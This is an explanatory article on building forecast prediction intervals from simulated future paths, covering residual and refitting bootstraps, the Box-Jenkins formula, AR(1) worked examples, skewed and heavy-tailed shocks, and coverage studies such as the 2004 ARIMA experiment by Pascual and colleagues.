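# Forecast intervals from simulated future paths: bootstrap simulation with ARMAX, exponential smoothing and neural autoregressive models

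## How simulated futures become a forecast and an interval

A time series is a set of measurements in time order, such as monthly gas production or hourly electricity demand. Forecasters usually want a point forecast, which is a single best guess for each coming period, and some idea of how far off that guess may be. A prediction interval expresses this uncertainty as a range meant to contain the future observation with a stated probability, very often 95%. Some models have a formula for the interval, but simulation works for almost any model that can run forward one step at a time. The forecaster generates thousands of possible futures from the fitted model, averages them to get the point forecast, and uses their spread to get the interval. If the random shocks in those futures come from the model's own past errors, the procedure is a bootstrap, which means treating a sample as a stand-in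 for the population and drawing from it repeatedly.

### Series, shocks and residuals

The horizon, written h, is the number of steps ahead being forecast. The forecast distribution at each horizon describes the values the future observation might take and how probable each one is, given the data so far. Point forecasts and prediction intervals both summarize that distribution. OTexts' *8.5 Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a section of the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, distinguishes forecasting methods, which are algorithms that produce point forecasts, from statistical models, which also describe the random process behind the data and so yield the entire distribution. Two models can give the same point forecasts but different intervals.

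It is easy to confuse a prediction interval with a confidence interval, which is a range for an unknown fixed quantity such as a mean. In the regression formulas in course notes from McGill University, the two differ only by an added 1 under the square root. In the simplest case, with n independent observations, a standard deviation s and a multiplier t close to 2, the confidence interval for the mean is the sample mean ± t·s·√(1/n), and the prediction interval for the next observation is the sample mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n). For 100 observations with a standard deviation of 10, that is about ±2.0 for the mean and ±19.9 for the next observation. A bigger sample would shrink the ±2.0 towards zero, but it could not bring the prediction interval much below ±19.6, because the next observation would still vary randomly around the mean. Specialists mix up the terms too. *Package {forecast}* (Hyndman,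 Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2026), the manual of a forecasting package for the language R, calls prediction intervals "confidence intervals" in the help text for one of the package's plots.

Most of the models that forecasters simulate fit one template:

y(t) = f(past values, inputs, past shocks) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the observation at time t, and f is its predictable part. The inputs are outside variables, such as temperature, whose future values the forecaster has to supply. The innovation, ε(t), is the unpredictable shock to the series at time t. In this template, a linear equation in last month's value and a neural network with hundreds of weights differ only in f.

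Forecasters can't observe the innovations, so they compute the residual, e(t), which is the observed value minus the fitted model's one-step forecast. It equals the innovation only if the model and its parameters are exactly right. In models that make the shock proportional, y(t) = f × (1 + ε(t)), "residual" can mean two different quantities. Hyndman and colleagues call the plain difference the response residual and the estimate of ε(t) the innovation residual. If the one-step forecast is 200 and the observation is 210, the response residual is 10 and the innovation residual is 0.05. Simulation needs the innovation residual, because the same 0.05 shock adds 20 on a path that has climbed to 400.

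### The algorithm

1. Fit the model to the observed series and hold its parameters fixed.
2. Compute the residuals and subtract their mean from each of them (centring).
3. Draw h shocks from the centred residuals, at random and with replacement.
4. Starting from the end of the data, compute f for the next period and add the first shock. Treat the result as an observation, compute f for the period after that, add the next shock, and carry on to horizon h. This gives one sample path.
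5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shocks until there are N paths.
6. At each horizon, take the mean or median of the N simulated values as the point forecast, and their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

In simple exponential smoothing, for example, f is the current level of the series, and after every observation the level moves by a fraction α of the shock. Suppose the level is 100, α is 0.3, and the drawn shocks are +4, −2 and +1. The first simulated value is 104, and the level rises by 1.2 to 101.2. The second value is 101.2 − 2 = 99.2, which lowers the level to 100.6, and the third is 100.6 + 1 = 101.6. The third value still includes part of the first shock, and the interval widens with the horizon because shocks carry over in this way. Adding shocks to the point forecast of 100 at every step without updating the level would give the same width at every horizon,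 which is too narrow for this model from the second step on.

Centring the residuals changes nothing in a regression with an intercept, because they already average exactly zero, as OTexts' *7.3 Evaluating the regression model* points out. In other models, the residuals may not average zero. In a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a shock, drawing shocks from residuals with a mean of 0.2 would raise the average path by 4 units over 20 steps, giving the forecast a trend that the model lacks. The Python library tsbootstrap centres the residuals before drawing from them.

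*R/simulate_forecasts.R* (2026), which does this computation in the forecast package, is a little over fifty lines long. It fills a table with one row per path and one column per horizon, then takes quantiles down each column, so each interval applies only to its own horizon. The chance that twelve monthly 95% intervals contain all twelve actual values is below 95%. It would be 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, if the forecast errors were independent from month to month, and it is somewhat higher if errors tend to run in the same direction.

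Some forecasts, such as a total over several months, use each simulated path as a whole. OTexts' *12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, forecasts total Australian gas production over six months by simulating 10,000 paths and adding up the six values in each. The quantiles of the 10,000 sums give the interval for the total. Adding up the six monthly lower limits, and likewise the upper limits, would generally give too wide an interval, because it assumes that all six months hit their lower limits, or their upper limits, at once.

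The choice between mean and median in step 6 depends on how errors are measured. The mean minimises the expected squared error and the median the expected absolute error. A common shortcut for the point forecast is to run the model forward once with every shock set to zero. This matches the mean of infinitely many simulated paths only when f is linear, so *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) uses simulated means and medians instead. For example, suppose f(y) = y²/10 and the next value is 8 or 12 with equal chance. The shortcut uses the average, 10, and forecasts 10 for the step after. The two possible paths lead to 6.4 and 14.4, whose mean is 10.4.

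Simulating future paths requires a model that forecasts iteratively, with each step building on the one before. A direct forecast instead uses a separate equation for each horizon, so it produces no path. *3. Bootstrapped prediction interval estimation*, from Victoria's Department of Treasury and Finance, starts with the iterative case and covers direct forecasts separately.

### Three procedures with overlapping names

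The algorithm above is a residual bootstrap with fixed parameters. It differs from parametric simulation only in step 3, where it draws the shocks from the residuals. Parametric simulation draws them from a fitted distribution, nearly always a normal one with the variance of the residuals. Drawing from the residuals lets the interval reflect skewness and occasional large shocks in the data. Both procedures are plug-in methods, which means they treat the estimated parameters as the true ones.

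A refitting bootstrap also simulates artificial histories and re-estimates the model on each, so the paths differ in their parameters as well as their shocks. *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* develops methods of this kind that aim to capture the variability of both the innovations and the estimates. They require N model fits instead of one, which is trivial for a small linear model but can be prohibitive for a large network.

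The names of software options are a poor guide to the procedures they run. In R's forecast package, "simulate" means drawing normal shocks, and "bootstrap" means resampling residuals with the parameters held fixed. Another R package, fable, uses the same two words but has a different default.

| Function | Interval by default | Option for resampled residuals | Default number of paths, if simulating |
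|---|---|---|---|
| forecast package, exponential smoothing and ARIMA models | analytic formula | bootstrap = TRUE | 5,000 |
| forecast package, neural networks | none; normal shocks once the user asks for intervals | bootstrap = TRUE | 1,000 |
| fable, neural networks | simulation with normal shocks | bootstrap = TRUE | 5,000 |

The gas example contains the same mistake, or could at least lead readers to make it. Its code calls the package's simulate function without further options. The function draws normal shocks by default, so the 10,000 paths are a parametric simulation.

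"Bootstrap" has other uses in forecasting. For example, the package by Hyndman and colleagues includes a bagged forecast, which fits a model to many resampled versions of the series and averages the point forecasts. The package reports the smallest and largest of those point forecasts as a range, but the manual warns that these "are not prediction intervals". The range shows how much the point forecasts differ and does not account for future shocks.

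### How many paths

Since N is finite, a simulated quantile is itself an estimate. Its standard error is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/N) ÷ (density of the forecast distribution at that quantile)

where p is the probability that defines the quantile. The square root is the standard error of the share of paths falling below a fixed point. Dividing by the density turns an error in probability into an error in the units of the series. For a standard normal distribution at p = 0.025 the density is 0.0584, and the standard error works out at 0.0845 with 1,000 paths and 0.0378 with 5,000. Set against a limit at −1.96, these are errors of roughly 4% and 2%. The median is easier, because values are denser there, and 1,000 paths pin it down to about 0.040. Halving any of these errors takes four times as many paths.

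Simulating more paths removes only this error. If the fitted model has only 40 residuals, every simulated value at horizon 1 is the point forecast plus one of 40 numbers, each with probability 2.5%. The lower end of a 95% interval therefore depends on the one or two most negative residuals. A million paths would estimate that limit very precisely, but the limit would still depend just as much on those two residuals.

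### What the interval takes for granted

freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) lists five sources of error in a time-series forecast. They are the random shocks, the parameter estimates, the choice of settings such as the number of lags, doubt about whether the model was right for the historical data, and doubt about whether it will stay right. Standard intervals usually count only the shocks. So does the residual bootstrap with fixed parameters. It describes the shocks more faithfully, and everything else on the list comes back as an assumption.

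- The innovations are independent and share one distribution. Drawing residuals in random order wipes out any pattern in their order. If large shocks cluster, as they do in financial returns, the simulated paths spread them evenly, and the intervals come out too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones. Regression has a version of this problem, which University of Virginia Library's *Bootstrapping Residuals for Linear Models with Heteroskedastic Errors Invites Trouble* takes up. A partial remedy is to draw runs of consecutive values, so that short patterns survive; *16 Uncertainty Quantification* describes such a block bootstrap for resampling the training data.
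- The model is correct. If f misses something predictable, the missed part ends up in the residuals, and the simulation treats it as noise. This is why forecasters check that innovation residuals look like white noise, with no correlation from one to the next. Passing the check is necessary and proves rather little, since several different models can pass it on the same series.
- The parameter estimates are close to the true values. With a long series and a small model this may be harmless. With a short series it often is not.
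- The residuals are a fair sample of future shocks. They tend to be too small, because fitting consists of making them small. Least squares with 5 coefficients and 50 observations leaves residuals with, on average, 10% less variance than the innovations, which makes a one-step interval about 5% too narrow. Flexible models can do far worse: Hyndman and colleagues warn that an overfitted neural network can have arbitrarily small residuals, and with them misleadingly narrow intervals. *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* uses predictive residuals against the same bias. These are errors at points that the model did not see when it was fitting.
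- The future behaves like the past. At horizon 1 a residual bootstrap cannot produce a shock larger than the largest in the sample, and at any horizon it knows nothing of a change in policy or technology that has yet to happen.

Even when all of these hold, the stated probability is an approximation that improves as the series gets longer. The tsbootstrap documentation describes the coverage of the package's intervals as approximate, with no guarantee for finite samples.

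### Coverage, width and the interval score

The stated probability of an interval is its nominal level. Coverage is the share of future values that the intervals actually contain, and a method with 95% intervals and 85% coverage is overconfident. Measuring coverage precisely takes many forecasts. With 100 independent forecasts and a true coverage of 95%, the observed share has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so finding 91 of 100 values inside their intervals is weak evidence of a fault. Forecasts from overlapping periods of one series carry less information than independent ones. Researchers therefore often generate artificial series from a known process, which gives them as many future values as they need. tsbootstrap's *Forward forecast intervals* does this on a small scale, checking its intervals against fresh future paths. The model in such tests is usually correct by design,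 so they leave out the errors that come from using the wrong model.

Coverage is also easy to satisfy in useless ways. A forecaster could give an infinitely wide interval 95 times out of 100 and an absurd one the other five times, and end up with coverage of 95%. Width therefore has to count as well, and the interval score combines the two. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and an observation y, the score is

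(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. At the 95% level α is 0.05, so each unit of a miss costs 40. An interval from 90 to 110 scores 20 if the observation is 100, and 20 + 40 × 3 = 140 if it is 113. The more cautious interval from 85 to 115 scores 30 both times.

With the multiplier 2/α, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true quantiles, not a wider or narrower interval. Raising the upper limit by one unit always adds one unit of width, but it reduces the penalty by 2/α units whenever the observation lies above the limit. The two effects balance when the probability of lying above is α/2. For a 95% interval this probability is 2.5%, so the upper limit belongs at the 97.5% quantile, and the same reasoning puts the lower limit at the 2.5% quantile. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and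 colleagues, 2021) is an introduction to scores of this type for people who forecast epidemics. The interval score is in the units of the series, so anyone averaging it over series of very different sizes has to rescale it first.

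## A first-order autoregression: the formula and the simulation compared

An interval formula and a simulation ought to agree when the model is linear and the shocks are normal. The easiest place to check this is a model with a single coefficient. In a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a shock:

y(t) = 0.8·y(t−1) + ε(t)

The innovations are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. The coefficient 0.8 is the true value; an estimated coefficient would add its own error, mainly in short series. Suppose the last observation, y(T), is 2.5. Setting the future shocks to zero gives point forecasts of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 for the next period, then 1.6, then 1.28, and so on towards zero, the mean of the series.

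### The forecast error as a sum of shocks

Substituting each equation into the next one separates what the forecaster knows from what is still to come:

y(T+1) = 0.8·y(T) + ε(T+1)

y(T+2) = 0.64·y(T) + ε(T+2) + 0.8·ε(T+1)

y(T+3) = 0.512·y(T) + ε(T+3) + 0.8·ε(T+2) + 0.64·ε(T+1)

The term in y(T) is the point forecast, so the rest of each line is the forecast error. A shock counts in full when it arrives and loses a fifth of its effect at every step after that. Statisticians call the numbers 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on the moving-average weights of the model, and write them as 1, ψ₁, ψ₂. Since the shocks are independent, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

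forecast error variance = σ² × (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ²(h−1))

where σ² is the innovation variance. This is the Box-Jenkins formula, after the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins. *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter, derives it for ARIMA models in general, a family that combines autoregression, moving averages of past shocks and differencing. If the shocks are normal, the forecast error is normal too, and the 95% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance.

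| Horizon | Point forecast | Error variance | 95% half-width | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 1.96 | 0.04 to 3.96 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.64 | 2.51 | −0.91 to 4.11 |
| 3 | 1.28 | 2.05 | 2.81 | −1.53 to 4.09 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 2.75 | 3.25 | −2.98 to 3.52 |
| Limit | 0 | 2.78 | 3.27 | −3.27 to 3.27 |

For an AR(1) with coefficient φ, the squared weights form a geometric series, so the forecast error variance is σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²). As h grows, it approaches the variance of the series itself, σ²/(1 − φ²), which is 1/0.36 = 2.78 here. Far enough ahead, the last observation no longer helps, and the interval is the range that contains the series 95% of the time.

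The chapter applies the formula to 35 measurements of a colour property from an industrial process. The estimated coefficient is 0.57, the mean 74.3, the shock variance 24.8 and the last observation 67. The 95% interval is 60.4 to 79.9 one step ahead and 62.4 to 86.2 ten steps ahead, by which time the forecast and the interval's width have almost stopped changing. These limits treat the estimates as exact. Hitchcock remarks in *STAT 520*, a set of lecture slides with the same example, that this has little effect in large samples, though 35 observations is not many.

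With a coefficient of 1, the model is a random walk and all its weights are 1, so the variance is h·σ² and grows without limit. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warns that people use h·σ² as an approximation for other models, where it can be badly wrong. For the AR(1) with coefficient 0.8, it gives a half-width of 6.20 at horizon 10, nearly double the correct 3.25.

### Three paths by hand

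Suppose a fitted model has eight residuals: −1.6, −1.1, −0.6, −0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.7. Their mean is zero and their variance is 1.02, close to the true variance of 1. Each path uses three draws from this list, with replacement.

| Path | Shocks drawn | y(T+1) | y(T+2) | y(T+3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −1.1, 0.3 | 2.90 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| B | −1.6, 0.5, −0.6 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| C | 1.7, −0.1, 1.7 | 3.70 | 2.86 | 3.99 |

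In path A, the first value is 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, the second is 0.8 × 2.9 − 1.1 = 1.22, and the third is 0.8 × 1.22 + 0.3 = 1.28. The averages across the three paths at each step are 2.33, 1.63 and 1.77. They are not very close to the point forecasts of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.28, but three paths are too few to expect a close match.

Eight residuals give 8 equally likely values at horizon 1, 64 combinations at horizon 2 and 512 at horizon 3. These are few enough to list in full instead of simulating thousands of paths. Sorting the resulting values at each horizon gives the quantiles that the simulation would converge to as the number of paths grows.

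| Horizon | 95% interval from the formula | 95% interval from the eight residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 0.40 to 3.70 |
| 2 | −0.91 to 4.11 | −0.88 to 4.02 |
| 3 | −1.53 to 4.09 | −1.50 to 4.03 |

The one-step interval is too narrow because its ends are the smallest and largest residuals. From the second step on, the agreement is surprisingly good for a sample of eight, since sums of residuals fill in the gaps between the individual values. However, this list makes the agreement look better than it might be with real data. A real sample of eight could easily have a variance of 0.5 or 1.5, which would make every interval too narrow or too wide.

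If the shocks are drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, the simulated paths have exactly the forecast distribution given by the formula, and the results differ only because the number of paths is finite. With 5,000 paths, the standard error at horizon 3 is about 0.05 for each 95% limit and 0.02 for the mean. For a single-period interval, simulation has no advantage over the formula in this case, except perhaps as a check on the code.

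The mean of the simulated paths matches the point forecast, as in any linear model, even if the shocks are not normal. At each step, the average simulated value is 0.8 times the previous average plus the average shock. The average shock is zero, so the simulated average follows the same recursion as the point forecast.

### Skewed shocks

The formula uses only the variance of the shocks and takes the shape from the normal quantiles. To see what happens when that shape is wrong, we can use X − 1 as the shock, where X is drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. These centred exponential shocks still have mean zero and variance 1, but they never fall below −1 and have a long upper tail.

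X exceeds a value x with probability e⁻ˣ, so the exact limits are easy to compute. One step ahead, the central 95% of forecast errors lie between −ln(0.975) − 1 = −0.97 and −ln(0.025) − 1 = 2.69. The normal interval still runs from −1.96 to 1.96. Its coverage is 1 − e^(−2.96), or 94.8%, which is close to the intended 95%. But no error can be below −1, so every miss is on the high side, and 5.2% of shocks exceed the upper limit when only 2.5% should. A shop that stocked up to that limit would run out about twice as often as planned.

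The interval score shows the fault in the normal interval that coverage does not. The normal interval is 3.92 wide and has an expected penalty of 2.07, so its expected score is 5.99, which is worse than the correct interval's 4.68.

Coverage is also wrong at the 80% level, where the normal interval covers about 90% of future values. It is 2.56 wide, and the correct interval is 2.20 wide.

Pascual, Romo and Ruiz (2004), in *Bootstrap Predictive Inference for ARIMA Processes*, found nearly the same figures with estimated models. They generated 1,000 series from an ARIMA model with exponential shocks, computed 80% intervals from each, and checked them against 1,000 simulated future values. With 100 observations, the one-step normal interval averaged 2.53 in width and covered 88.9% of the future values, with 0.5% falling below it and 10.6% above. Their bootstrap interval, which draws from the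 residuals and re-estimates the model, averaged 2.19 in width and covered 78.6%, with the misses split about evenly between the two sides.

The normal interval became less accurate with more data. Its coverage was 84.6% with 25 observations, 87.4% with 50 and 88.9% with 100, moving towards the theoretical 89.8% and away from the nominal 80%. A longer series improves the estimate of the variance but does not correct the assumed normal shape. In the short series, estimation errors lowered the coverage and so offset part of the excess. Lam and Veall, in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for single period regression forecasts*, also find that the standard formula for regression becomes less accurate as the sample grows.

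Exponential shocks make a normal interval too wide at the 80% level, but other shapes make it cover too few outcomes. Pascual and colleagues used a mixture in which 90% of shocks come from a normal distribution centred on −1 and 10% from one centred on 9. The mixture has a standard deviation of 3.16, so the normal 95% limits are about ±6.2, and nearly all the shocks around 9 lie beyond them. In a moving-average model with 100 observations, the one-step 95% normal interval covered 90.2% of outcomes. Its average width was 12.37, close to the correct 12.56, but it was in the wrong place.

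Chatfield recommends checking residuals for skewness and heavy tails before using normal quantiles. He cites a 1971 study of business telephone lines in which the forecast errors looked more like a gamma distribution, which is skewed, than a normal one. He also mentions taking logarithms, which often makes errors in growing economic series more symmetric. A 95% interval for the logarithm converts directly into a 95% interval for the original variable, although converting the point forecast biases it. Where a logarithm or similar transformation works, the formula may be adequate and simulation unnecessary.

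### How the shape changes with the horizon

At longer horizons the forecast error adds up several shocks, and sums of independent shocks tend to be closer to normal than the shocks themselves. For the AR(1) with centred exponential shocks, the exact results for the first three horizons, and approximate ones for the limit, are:

| Horizon | Skewness of the error | Correct 95% range of the error | Normal 95% range | Coverage of the normal 80% interval |
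|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.97 to 2.69 | ±1.96 | 89.8% |
| 2 | 1.44 | −1.58 to 3.24 | ±2.51 | 88.0% |
| 3 | 1.21 | −1.94 to 3.51 | ±2.81 | 85.2% |
| Limit | 0.89 | about −2.5 to 3.9 | ±3.27 | about 83% |

Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution. The skewness of a weighted sum of shocks equals the skewness of the shocks times the sum of the cubed weights, divided by the 1.5 power of the sum of the squared weights. In *Miscellaneous models topics*, Li credits Davies, Spedding and Watson (1980) with studying skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) in models of this kind. Hydrology was one motivation for such models.

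The mismatch shrinks but does not go away. At horizon 3 the normal 95% interval still misses only on the high side, because its lower limit of −2.81 is below the smallest possible error, −2.44. Adding more shocks stops helping because the older ones carry hardly any weight. Mallows, in *Linear processes are nearly Gaussian*, proved that a weighted sum of independent shocks is close to normal if the largest weight is small, after scaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1. As the horizon grows, the largest scaled weight in an AR(1) approaches √(1 − φ²). This limit is 0.14 for φ = 0.99 but 0.6 for φ = 0.8, where the latest shock alone accounts for 36% of the variance.

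The forecast error of a random walk gets much closer to normal as the horizon grows. All its weights are equal, and with exponential shocks the skewness is 2/√h, which falls to 0.58 after 12 steps and 0.2 after 100. A series with no memory has the same error distribution at every horizon, so the normal approximation never improves. For a moving-average model, it improves for a few steps and then stops. One such model in the experiments by Pascual and colleagues has weights of 1, −0.3 and 0.7, and zero after that. With exponential shocks and 100 observations, the normal 80% interval covered 88.6% at one step and 85.2% at three. Coverage would be no better at thirty steps, because the forecast error would still consist of three shocks.

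With very skewed shocks, the problem can persist even in models with a longer memory. Zagdanski (2001), in *Prediction Intervals for Stationary Time Series Using the Sieve Bootstrap Method*, simulated an autoregression with lognormal shocks, whose skewness is about 6. His normal 80% intervals covered 93% of future values at one step and 91% at ten. They used the true autocovariances of the process, so estimation error did not cause the excess coverage. The interval was 1.6 times as wide at ten steps as at one, so the latest shock still had a scaled weight of about 0.62, similar to that in the AR(1) above.

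Intervals from the simpler of Zagdanski's two bootstraps covered just 72% to 77% over the ten horizons, and at one step they were only 1.71 wide, against 2.56 for the normal intervals. With 100 simulated series, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 4 points, but ten results in a row below 80% are hard to attribute to chance. In *Prediction Intervals for Time Series*, Mukhopadhyay attributes the low coverage of this kind of bootstrap to residuals that understate the variance of the innovations, and to ignoring the sampling error of the mean. Intervals from the second bootstrap, which divides each simulated error by its estimated standard deviation, covered 75% to 83%.

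The long-run distribution does not have to be normal either. Balakrishna (2021) points out in *Linear Time Series Models with Non-Gaussian Innovations* that non-normal innovations can give the series a distribution from a different family. If the innovations have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, the Box-Jenkins formula cannot be used, because it requires a finite σ².

Replacing 1.96 in the formula with quantiles of the residuals works one step ahead, and Chatfield suggests something similar for heavy tails. At longer horizons, the forecast error is a sum of shocks whose distribution has a different shape from that of a single shock, so the one-step quantiles no longer fit. With exponential shocks at horizon 3, multiplying the one-step quantiles of −0.97 and 2.69 by the standard deviation of 1.43 gives a range of −1.40 to 3.85, while the correct range is −1.94 to 3.51. Simulation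 accounts for the change in shape because each path adds up the shocks.

### Shocks larger than any in the sample

Resampling cannot draw a shock larger than the largest residual. Suppose there are 30 residuals and, in resampling's favour, that they equal the innovations exactly. The next shock is equally likely to take any rank among the 31, so it has a 1 in 31 chance of exceeding all the earlier ones and the same chance of falling below them all. The widest one-step interval that resampling can produce, from the smallest residual to the largest, therefore covers the next shock 29/31 of the time on average, or 93.5%. The nominal 95%, 99% and 99.9% intervals are all equal to this one. Average coverage of 95% requires at least 39 residuals, and 99% requires at least 199.

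The results also vary widely between samples. With centred exponential shocks, the largest of 30 shocks is 2.99 on average, not far from the correct upper limit of 2.69, but its standard deviation is 1.27. The lower limit is easier to estimate because the smallest of 30 shocks is nearly always very close to −1. Resampling is therefore least reliable in the long tail, even though that tail was the main reason for resampling.

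The ceiling rises somewhat at longer horizons. At horizon 3, the AR(1) error can reach 2.44 times the largest residual if a path draws that residual three times in a row. This helps little when the tails are heavy, because an extreme value three steps ahead usually comes from one very large shock, and the sample may not contain one.

A mild remedy is to smooth the residuals by adding a little normal noise to each one drawn. This fills the gaps between residuals and lets shocks go slightly past the largest one. For 30 residuals with a standard deviation of 1, a common rule of thumb sets the standard deviation of the noise at about 0.54, which raises the variance by 29% unless the forecaster shrinks the shocks to compensate. In the exponential case, smoothing would also produce some shocks below −1, which are impossible. Normal noise has thin tails, so adding it gives no real information about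 how heavy the tail of the shocks is.

A further step is to fit a heavy-tailed distribution, usually Student's t, which has one parameter for the weight of the tails but is symmetric. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, resample the middle of the distribution and fit each tail separately. They divide daily returns by a changing estimate of volatility, which leaves 1,000 residuals. To draw a shock, they pick a residual at random. If it is among the 100 largest or the 100 smallest, they replace it with a draw from a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a high threshold. Otherwise they keep it.

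For one stretch of the Standard & Poor's index, they estimated the one-in-1,000 loss at about 5.8 standard deviations, compared with 3.1 under a normal distribution. They estimated the one-in-1,000 gain at only 3.3, so no symmetric distribution can match both.

They then tested one-day limits on five long series, counting the days on which the loss exceeded the limit. At the 99.5% level the counts were:

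| Series | Expected | Normal | Student's t | Pareto tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P index | 37 | 63 | 45 | 43 |
| DAX index | 26 | 44 | 32 | 24 |
| BMW shares | 26 | 57 | 18 | 29 |
| Dollar–pound rate | 16 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| Gold | 17 | 33 | 20 | 18 |

The normal limits are plainly too low in the tail. Nearer the middle of the distribution they can be too high, as for BMW at the 95% level, where 210 losses exceeded them instead of the expected 257. The case for Pareto tails over Student's t is weaker. McNeil and Frey say that the t-distribution fails when the tails are asymmetric, yet their significance test did not reject it in any of the 15 combinations of series and level. The Pareto tails usually came closer to the expected count, and *Simultaneous Confidence Bands for Conditional Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* describes McNeil and Frey's two-stage approach as now standard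 in its field.

McNeil and Frey compared plain resampling with the Pareto method on artificial samples of 1,000 draws from a t-distribution, not in the backtest. The Pareto method estimated the 99% quantile more precisely than the sample quantile did. They accept that plain resampling may work well with very long records, such as 13 years of daily data.

All of this is hard to apply to short series. Even with 100 losses to fit, the estimated tail-heaviness parameter for the S&P was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.12. With 30 residuals, the top tenth is only three values. A forecaster who needs a 99% limit from so few residuals must use outside information, perhaps from longer records of similar series, or assume a distribution that the data can hardly test.

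## Short series and estimated parameters: the 2004 ARIMA experiment

The intervals in the AR(1) example treated the coefficient of 0.8 as known. A forecaster who estimates it from 25 observations gets a number that is somewhat off, and the error carries over into every forecast. Pascual and colleagues split the forecast error accordingly:

future value − forecast = (future value − ideal forecast) + (ideal forecast − forecast)

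The ideal forecast is the one the true coefficients would give. The first bracket contains only future shocks, so a longer history does not reduce it. The second comes from estimating the coefficients, and it shrinks as the series gets longer. The Box-Jenkins formula and the residual bootstrap with fixed parameters both omit the second bracket.

### What an estimated coefficient adds

In an AR(1) with a known mean of zero, the least-squares estimate of φ has a standard error of about √((1 − φ²)/n), which is √(0.36/25) = 0.12 here. If the last observation is 3, the one-step forecast is 3 times the estimate, so its standard error is 0.36 and its variance is 0.13. The next shock has variance 1 and is independent of past data, so the variance of the forecast error is 1 + 0.13 = 1.13. A plug-in interval, which uses a variance of 1, is therefore about 6% too narrow, and its coverage is about 93.5%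 instead of 95%.

The addition depends on the last value of the series. If that value were zero, an error in the coefficient would not affect the forecast. Averaged over the possible last values, the addition is 1/n, or 0.04, for each estimated coefficient. Here the last value is 3, which is 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the addition is larger than average.

The forecast at horizon h is 3φ̂ʰ, where φ̂ is the estimate of the coefficient φ. A small error in φ̂ changes the forecast by about 3hφʰ⁻¹ times that error.

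| Horizon | Variance from shocks | Variance from the coefficient | Extra width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 6% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.48 | 11% |
| 5 | 2.48 | 0.54 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.75 | 0.23 | 4% |

The extra width eventually fades because the forecast approaches zero whatever the coefficient is. It would not fade if the forecaster also had to estimate the mean. The average of 25 observations from this process has a variance of about 0.8. At long horizons, all of this is added to the variance of 2.78 from the shocks, so the interval has to be 14% wider.

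So one could correct the formula by hand, at least roughly. But a power of a normal estimate is not normal, so with estimated coefficients the forecast error at longer horizons is not quite normal even if the shocks are. Pascual and colleagues give this as a reason to bootstrap even with normal shocks.

### Simulating the past as well as the future

A refitting bootstrap measures estimation error by re-estimating the model on artificial histories. Over a thousand repetitions, the estimated coefficients vary about as much as they would over a thousand real samples.

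A forecast from an autoregression of order p uses the last p values, so it has to start from the values that actually occurred, but an artificial history simulated forwards will end at different values.

Thombs and Schucany (1990), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregression*, get around this by simulating backwards. A stationary autoregression has the same correlations in both directions of time, so an equation with the same coefficients can express each value in terms of the p values after it, plus an error. Their procedure is:

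1. Fit the model and compute residuals in both directions.
2. Fix the last p values of the artificial history at the real ones.
3. Work back from there to the first period, drawing backward residuals at random.
4. Estimate the coefficients from this history.
5. Simulate forwards from the real last values, using the new coefficients and randomly drawn forward residuals.

Every artificial history now ends as the real one did, but the method works only for models that can run backwards. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities* (2001), also point out that if the shocks are not normal, the backward errors are uncorrelated but not independent, so drawing them at random is not quite right. Moving-average models cause a worse problem because, written as autoregressions, they have infinitely many lags, so in principle the forecaster would have to fix the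 entire series.

Cao and co-authors (1997) simplified the procedure by leaving out the artificial histories, which reduces it to the residual bootstrap with fixed parameters. This is very fast, but the intervals again don't account for error in the estimated coefficients.

Pascual and colleagues noticed that the history used for estimation and the values used for forecasting do not have to match. Their 2004 method has five steps:

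1. Compute the residuals, centre them, and multiply them by √((n − p)/(n − 2p)) to undo the shrinkage caused by fitting. For 25 observations and two lags, this makes them 4.7% larger.
2. Simulate an artificial history forwards, without requiring it to end anywhere in particular, and estimate the coefficients from it.
3. Discard that history. Starting from the real last p values, simulate the future with the new coefficients and freshly drawn residuals.
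4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 1,000 times.
5. Take the quantiles of the simulated values at each horizon.

Suppose the coefficient estimated from the real data is 0.8, the last value is 3, and two artificial histories give estimates of 0.65 and 0.85. The first value on the first path is then 0.65 × 3 = 1.95 plus a shock, and on the second path it is 0.85 × 3 = 2.55 plus a shock. Without refitting, both would be 0.8 × 3 = 2.40 plus a shock. For a model with moving-average terms, step 3 also keeps the last few real residuals, since the forecast depends on them.

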